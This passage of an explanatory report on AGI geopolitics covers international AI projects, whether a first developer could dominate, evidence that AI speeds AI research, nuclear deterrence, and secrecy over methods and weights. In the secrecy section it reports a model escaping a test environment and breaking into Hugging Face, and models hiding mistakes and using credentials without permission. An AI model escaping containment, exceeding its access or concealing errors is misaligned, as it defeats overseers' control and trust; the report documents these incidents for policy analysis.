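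A laboratory that included China would aim to end the race. Both leading countries would have to give up their separate projects, and each would need proof that the other wasn't running a secret one. The members would also have to decide where to put the computers, since the host country could seize them in a crisis.

Supporters of an international AGI project often use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Former enemies share expensive equipment there, but CERN publishes its results and does no military work, while an AGI laboratory would have to keep its model's weights secret. The American companies' planned spending for 2026 is several hundred times CERN's annual budget. International projects can also be slow. The members of ITER, a fusion reactor project in France, include the United States, China and Russia. They signed their agreement in 2006 and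 now expect research to begin in 2034.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes international control without one central laboratory. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leading developers. The main powers also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' AI hardware. The plan would spread power more widely than MAGIC, but it needs a deal between the United States and China going far beyond the "joint guardrails" Trump announced in November 2026.

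## Would the first developer gain lasting power over the others?

A seven-month lead, about what the United States had over China in the spring of 2026, would probably not by itself give the first developer lasting power. The lead would have to grow, and the leader would have to turn it into weapons and wealth before its rivals copied the technology. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that this would let the first developer dominate the others.

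### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom set a high standard for a decisive strategic advantage, which had to be sufficient for "complete world domination". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence would gain such an advantage. They assemble the argument from the writings of Bostrom, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others. It has four steps:

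1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts.
2. A small lead grows. The leader's AI speeds up its research, which produces better AI, while its rivals are still working at the old pace.
3. The leader turns its AI into military and economic power, for example by designing new weapons, disabling enemy networks and automating factories.
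4. Rivals can't catch up. The leader might stop their AI projects by force or threats, or its economy might simply outgrow theirs.

Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that the first developer would gain lasting power in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In one part, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. He also thinks the leader's economy could grow by tens of percent a year and leave the others far behind within ten years. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

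A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal speed, so a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary military progress. That is an advantage, but armies often face opponents whose equipment is six years newer without being helpless. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore holds only if the lead is longer, progress is even faster, or a new weapon leaves older forces with no defence.

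### How a seven-month lead could grow

Suppose two developers are seven months apart, and each one's research speed doubles when its AI reaches the same threshold. In the seven months before the follower reaches the threshold, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old speed. After that both work at double speed, so the gap in capability stays at 14 months of old-speed progress. The follower still reaches every level of capability seven months after the leader.

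The general rule is

gap in capability = research speed × gap in time

The difference between seven and 14 months of progress is large. METR previously found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On that trend, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times as long, and a model 14 months ahead can complete tasks about 11 times as long.

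Theft or publication shortens the time by which the follower trails the leader. If the follower got copies of the leader's models three months after the leader built them, the gap in capability would equal six months of progress at the old speed, which is smaller than the gap before the acceleration. But each month of secrecy would also add twice as much to the leader's advantage as it used to.

The lead grows much faster if research keeps accelerating. In the next table, the speed of research doubles at the threshold and doubles again each time the developer makes as much progress as would have taken 14 months at the old speed. The follower goes through the same stages seven months later.

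| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader's position (months of old-speed progress past the threshold) | Follower's position | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10.5 | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| 12.25 | 42 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| 13.1 | 56 | 12.25 | 43.75 |

Each stage takes half as long as the one before, so the leader's progress would become infinite in month 14. Something would stop it before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed amount of time. If research levelled off at eight times the old speed, the gap would settle at 56 months of progress at the old speed. If new ideas became so hard to find that research fell back to its old speed, the gap would shrink to seven months again. The argument for dominance therefore depends less on whether AI speeds up research than on how much and for how long.

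### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

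The main measurement is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's index might have understated its earlier progress, or Anthropic might tune its models to public benchmarks less than its competitors do.

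*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Without AI's help, on these numbers, Anthropic would be progressing only about 20% faster than before. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

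Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear when the internal models are included. A rival government that watched only released models might therefore miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

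A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. With c for the yearly contribution of compute and a for that of algorithms, the new contribution of algorithms must be

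2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

so algorithms must improve 2 + c/a times as fast as before. Cotra's assumptions make this 2.5 to 3. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, as in the earlier calculation of the Chinese gap, it is about 3.3.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

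This model also suggests that automation favours the country with more chips. Suppose a Chinese developer has as many researchers as an American one but a fifth of the compute. Its research output is √(1 × 1/5), or 45% of the American developer's. Once AI does the researchers' work, labour also depends on chips, and the output falls to √(1/5 × 1/5), or 20%. The seven-month gap might then grow.

Anthropic's acceleration may have another explanation. In a comment on the METR assessment, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed when the company began using reinforcement learning on a large scale in 2024 to train models to reason. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to AI doing the research, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may have gone through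 the same change a year later. If so, its acceleration came from a single improvement in training and is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

That explanation fits the public data well, including the smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers combined. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks progress was still fast a year later mostly because of AI. Its reasons are redacted, so the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

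OpenAI's pretraining records seem to show an even sharper change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code to support a proposal for shared safety limits (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

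This result also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. After solving its problems, OpenAI could make a one-time gain by applying the accumulated ideas and a large stock of unused compute within a few months.

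A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that models gain abilities seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, makes the same point about loss as a measure. METR's and Epoch's capability indexes don't show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use long answers, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

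AI was also still weak at some parts of research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests and added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

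AI was probably speeding up well-specified research at leading companies by the autumn of 2026. The evidence doesn't yet show a series of accelerations like the one in the table. Cotra thinks that such a series could follow quickly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Does the leader need to reach a certain level or a certain distance?

Many supporters of the dominance argument imagine a level of AI capability that gives its owner power over everyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think the advantage may instead depend on how far ahead the developer is. For example, a developer at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29.

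This would be hard to achieve under the rule from the worked example. Capability has no natural levels, but suppose each level took a year of progress at the old speed. A 15-level lead would then equal 180 months of progress. A developer seven months ahead would have that lead only if research ran at about 26 times its old speed. METR estimates a doubling.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the leader could keep even its original lead. If each improvement takes more compute and data than the last, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up to it. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, and current security can't reliably stop a determined state from stealing the model weights. Such a state might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

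The reply is that AI might find more efficient algorithms even while extra compute and data bring smaller returns, and each new model could then help make the next one more efficient. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could produce a large lead if the improvements didn't shrink too quickly. Theft would then be a weaker safeguard, because a thief with fewer chips would start to fall behind again soon after copying the leader's model.

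A small lead could also matter more in contests that a single success can decide than in the economy or most of warfare. In hacking, for example, an attacker might need only one flaw that the defender's slightly older AI had missed.

### Five ways AGI could shift power

Analysts at CNAS identify five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. They expect all five to be complicated and to have limits, and warn that turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable.

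The first mechanism is economic growth and greater productive capacity. AGI could do the work of millions of engineers, but it would have to be cheaper than the alternatives. A country would also still need power stations, materials and customers.

AGI could also give one state more influence over the world's information. That state could use it to write news, run popular assistants and produce propaganda in every language. Other governments could block those services, as China already does with foreign websites, or promote domestic ones, so this influence would be greatest in countries without their own AI companies.

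New military capabilities are the mechanism on which the dominance argument mainly relies. They include better intelligence, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could instead harm the country that built AGI first. Even an AGI that followed instructions would pose dangers to its developer, such as misuse by the developer's own officials. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such risks would limit how the winner could safely use its advantage.

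Finally, rapid job losses from AGI could divide the leading country, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the impact on American society. Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winner of an AI race could count on stability at home. Countries that feared the leader could also ally against it.

### How quickly would AGI become military power?

Militaries have usually been slow to benefit from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used across the whole economy. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied this history and, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary of that 2023 work, think a state is unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. A military's strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons it has, so an army with 50 brilliantly designed drones will probably lose to one with 500,000 ordinary drones.

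Production time limits how much AGI can speed up a weapons programme. Suppose an air force takes three years to design a new aircraft and four years to build enough of them and train the crews. If AGI cuts the design work to one month, the programme takes 49 months instead of 84, a reduction of only about 40% even though design is 36 times as fast.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. If AGI solved robotics, it could speed up every stage of the programme. That might happen, but existing factories would have to make the first robots. If production decides who gains most, China's large manufacturing base could make it a strong military competitor even if it reached AGI second.

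Software is the clearest exception to slow military adoption. A cyber weapon needs no factory, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. In the British and American tests of July 2026, China's Kimi K3 was far less successful at hacking than the best American models. A few months' lead can therefore matter in hacking well before it changes how many ships or aircraft a country has. But defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, so a successful cyberattack is more likely to give the attacker a brief opportunity than lasting control.

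### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. A leader in AI would have to overcome this threat of retaliation before it could dominate China, Russia or the United States by force.

Rendall and colleagues describe the main ways the first developer might try to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. AI could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, so that the first developer could destroy them all at once. It could also make missile defence good enough to stop every warhead. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and concludes that the first developer's advantage would be decisive even against nuclear forces.

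The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in an essay for the Perry World House collection, whose contributors are divided over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, such as building more launchers, hiding them among decoys or delivering weapons by routes that missile defences don't cover.

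The attacker's difficulty is that it has to succeed almost every time. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The probability of stopping them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Suppose the first developer attacked a nuclear-armed rival and relied on missile defenses to stop the retaliation. If the rival launched 200 warheads and the defenses had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through 87% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each, the attacker would face an 18% risk of losing a city. It also couldn't test the whole defense system under real conditions before relying on it.

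This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of the dominance argument expect weapons that include cyberattacks that could completely disable a country's ability to retaliate. A single attack on the command system could prevent every launch, however many warheads the defender had. Nuclear states can reduce this danger by separating their communications from other networks and giving submarine crews instructions to follow if they lose contact.

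The leader would also need time to invent, build and deploy new sensors and interceptors, while the arsenals it wanted to neutralise already exist. Nuclear deterrence therefore seems likely to survive a lead of months, though perhaps not one of decades. It would do less to protect countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally, and it wouldn't stop the leader from gaining economic power.

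### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) argues that a country might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But after AGI, a larger economy could support more AI research and robots, which would make it grow faster. An early lead would then keep widening, and the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

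Davidson considers several objections and finds one fairly convincing: the followers could copy the leader's technology. They would save the cost of inventing it and might keep up even if the leader invented nearly everything. The economic argument therefore depends on secrecy as heavily as the military one does.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models the conditions under which copying wins. In the simplest case, in which hardware isn't a limit, the model tracks the leader's advantage in technology, x, and in how widely it uses AI, z. Once the initial head start has ended, they change as follows:

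dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Negative values of λₓ and λ_z mean that leads fade as rivals copy and adopt the technology. The parameter β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. If λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the lead fades when βρ is smaller than λₓλ_z and grows when βρ is larger.

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both λs are −0.25, and the feedbacks β and ρ are 0.05 and 0.1. The lead fades because the product of the feedbacks (0.005) is smaller than the product of the λs (0.0625). In another scenario, both λs are −0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9. The product of the feedbacks (0.81) is then larger than the product of the λs (0.04), so the lead grows even though AI isn't improving itself. A leader could therefore extend its lead through ordinary commercial success, by learning from its customers and spending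 the profits on more chips.

Sytsma also ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. After a six-month head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 45–53% of runs, depending on how fast investment adjusted. To open such a gap, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. The lead faded in only 20–22% of runs.

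These shares aren't probabilities. Sytsma had no historical data for β and ρ, so the simulations drew each at random from the whole range between zero and one. The average product of two such numbers is 0.25, four times the level at which leads start to grow in the scenario with λs of −0.25, so the choice of ranges itself makes growing leads common. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

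Followers achieved much more when they acted while the gap was small than when they waited until it was large. They could often delay or prevent a lead that came from wide use and reinvestment, but once AI had started improving itself, they could do little about the resulting lead.

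## What do AI companies and governments keep secret?

Leading American AI companies keep most of their training methods and nearly all their model weights secret. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had models far stronger than any they sold. This secrecy affects governments as well as customers, because a rival country can respond to a small lead only if it can see the lead. New methods tend to reach competitors within months. Weights can stay secret much longer, but a leak of weights is more serious.

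### Four kinds of secret

A developer can hide its methods, a model's weights, the existence of a capability, or evidence about the model's risks. It can also hide one of these and publish another. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights and described how it trained the model, but did not release the training data.

When a developer keeps its methods secret, rivals have to repeat expensive research. This benefits the developer and its investors, and also its government if the rivals are foreign. Outside scientists can't check how the developer got its results, or whether a high test score came from a better method or from training on similar questions.

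A developer that keeps a model's weights secret can charge for each use and cut off any user. Its customers can't be sure they are getting the same model as last week, and independent safety researchers can't examine the model's inner workings.

A hidden capability is most valuable in fields such as hacking, where defenders don't know which flaws to repair until they know what an attacker can do. When a company hides a capability, rival governments have to guess at it, and voters can't judge whether the company needs closer supervision. But companies also like to advertise new capabilities, and may announce one while limiting its use. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax did this in December 2026, when it announced that its M4 model could break modern encryption schemes for which nobody had published an attack.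 The company restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions.

Companies that hide evidence of risk may avoid regulation, lawsuits and the loss of customers. They can also have better reasons. A description of a weak safeguard helps attackers, and the evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's public report might have helped competitors. Whatever the reason, regulators and the public have to rely on the company's own account.

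OpenAI took more than a month to publish its full report on its most serious known accident. In the summer of 2026, one of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The report came out on 26 August. A legal commentary published on Huxiu adds that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. In September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026), the company introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting worrying behaviour by its models, though it still decides what counts as worrying.

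### From open publication to closed models

When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Less than a month later, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever argued that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He favoured sharing everything in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the emails in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

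OpenAI's public position on sharing its research changed gradually. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", though it promised to share more safety research. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2020 it published the size and design of GPT-3 but offered the model only through its own service.

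OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Its charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons for withholding information. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both led to the same decision.

The best broad measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about their data, models and policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, a decline that Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as significant. Part of the fall probably came from new questions and newly added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI found that those two disclosed nothing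 about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

The leading American developers ranked near the middle for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Business customers may give companies some incentive to be more open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on questions about how they build their models.

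After 2023, Chinese companies published the weights of many of their best models. But by December 2026, Ma reports, DeepSeek and MiniMax were delaying the release of their newest weights.

### Models that companies use but don't sell

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Companies rarely publish when they finish training a model, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable average for this delay.

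There is better evidence that the unreleased models of 2026 were much stronger than the public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies had far more powerful models than those they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, but the companies have shown some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open for more than 150 years.

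A model kept inside the company can still cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Companies benefit from their strongest models long before customers do. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely late in its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Employees may also get versions with fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. It adds that a model inside a company may be able to change code or start training runs, which no outside customer could let it do.

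Release delays also affect estimates of the gap between countries. If two countries hold back their models for different lengths of time, the gap between their best internal models is

internal gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public gap is eight months, and American companies wait seven months before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait two. The internal gap is then 13 months. If Chinese companies also start waiting seven months, the internal gap stays the same, but the public gap grows to 13 months. An observer who looked only at released models would think China had fallen further behind, when Chinese companies were only waiting longer to release them.

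### What the law makes companies disclose

No general US federal law requires a company to disclose a model it uses only internally. California has the most direct state rules. Since January 2026, its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others.

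Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in California's law. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define the word. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check them. A company could also assess a model in January and then retrain it daily. By March the model might be much more capable, although no single change was large enough for the company to report it.

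New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to register with the state. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. The Illinois law mentions development as well as release, according to Huxiu, but its main disclosure duties begin at release.

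In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals, a model inside such a system counts as already on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would therefore cover most models that companies use internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that internal models are exempt. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

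The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But a regulator can only ask about a model it knows or suspects exists, and these requests followed accidents that were already public.

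Charnock and colleagues propose more regular disclosure. Companies would publish, for example, how long their internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training code an expert reviews. Regulators and auditors would get the sensitive details in confidence. Disclosure would still carry risks, since a company that revealed a big shift of compute to internal research could lead its rivals to do the same.

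### How the American government protects AI knowledge

The US government has mostly dropped its formal security demands on AI laboratories. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but in May 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

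California requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. The companies already have commercial reasons to guard their weights. But if a foreign military stole a company's model, the company would suffer only part of the harm, so it may spend less on security than would be best for the country.

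Congress has paid more attention to Chinese espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June 2026 hearing at which David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, accused China of a broad campaign to steal American technology through hacking, spies, academic contacts and investment. John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" and opposed measures aimed at people of Chinese descent. Sweeping suspicion could also damage American laboratories, because many of their researchers come from China.

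### How the Chinese government protects AI knowledge

China puts more direct pressure on researchers. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, and they later made leading researchers at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get permission before going abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some have had to hand their passports to their employers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* compares the practice to an informal exit ban imposed without a court. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

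Chinese trade-secret rules have explicitly covered data and algorithms since June 2026, and they require companies to take measures such as limiting file access by employee rank, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China adds data, AI to trade secret rules to block leaks* (2026). Border rules that apply from September let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports.

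Chinese officials discussed making any leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Only one source described this part of the talks. The officials also considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 are narrower. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies but exclude anything already published, and companies could still serve foreigners through websites and apps. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling AI abroad while the government controlled transfers of the underlying technology.

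Travel limits make it harder for rivals to recruit Chinese researchers or question them at conferences. But they also make it harder for those researchers to learn from foreign colleagues, and may lead ambitious ones to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

### How long does a secret method last?

Employees who leave a company can take knowledge of its methods with them. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, and researchers often move between the leading laboratories. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which had a competing model two years later.

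Some people also take documents. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its designs from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, which learned of the theft from The New York Times in 2024.

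Rivals can also discover a secret method themselves. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results, and Moonshot published a similar method the same day. In November 2023, Reuters had reported on what was probably an early version of OpenAI's work, so OpenAI may have had the idea to itself for 14 months or more. The release of o1-preview gave rivals a valuable hint by showing that the approach worked.

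Other people can rediscover a secret even if it never leaks. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a new kind of encryption in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT independently found the same method in 1977, now called RSA after their initials.

A simple model combines the two risks. If s is the number of leaks to rivals expected each year and r is the yearly rate of independent rediscovery, a method stays exclusive for an average of

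T = 1 / (s + r) years

Suppose 200 people know a method, 10% of them leave each year, and a quarter of those take it to a rival, making five leaks a year. If rivals would need a year on average to find the method themselves (r = 1), the secret lasts about two months. If the company tells only 20 people, leaks fall to one every two years and the secret lasts eight months. Without any leaks, it would last a year. Rivals would also need time to put the method to use, so the practical advantage would last somewhat longer.

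These inputs are guesses, but they show why secrecy about staff and documents has a limited effect on methods that rivals are already close to finding. Automation would change both rates. If AI agents, which don't join competitors, did more of the research, fewer people might know each secret, but rivals with good research agents would also rediscover methods sooner.

### How long do secret weights last?

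A rival can train a model as good as a company's but won't end up with the same weights, so the company's weights stay secret until someone steals or leaks them.

A model's weights are harder to steal than an idea because the files are so large. MiniMax's M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, which take up 2.7 terabytes at one byte each. A thief could send them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in six hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, the transfer would take 25 days, giving its security staff much more time to notice.

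*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. It recommends keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. The fifth level would withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching it would take years of further work and help from national security agencies. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

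The known leaks of model weights involved weights that developers had already shared with outsiders. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had put a copy on the internet. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early version of a Mistral model. There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. But a competent spy agency would try to hide such a theft, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. Rivals can also use distillation, which is easier than stealing weights but copies only some of a model's abilities. Just Security describes distillation campaigns that were disclosed in February 2026.

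As far as the public knows, GPT-4's weights have remained secret for more than four years, but they lost most of their value much sooner. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so after about half a year, a stolen model was usually no better than one anyone could download for free.

The weights thus only have to stay secret for about six months to protect most of the developer's advantage. If a state had a 50% chance of stealing them in any year, and the risk stayed constant, they would survive six months with a probability of

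0.5^0.5 ≈ 71%

On these assumptions, weights are safer than a method that 200 people know, but losing them would be more serious. A country that stole finished weights could start running the model the same day, while one that learned a new method would still need the compute, data and engineers to train a model with it. The weights would slowly become obsolete, though, and the method would remain useful for training later models.

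The first AGI would attract much larger theft efforts than GPT-4 did. If the chance of theft rose to 90% a year, its weights would have a 32% chance of staying secret for six months.

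## How does secrecy change who gets the economic benefits?

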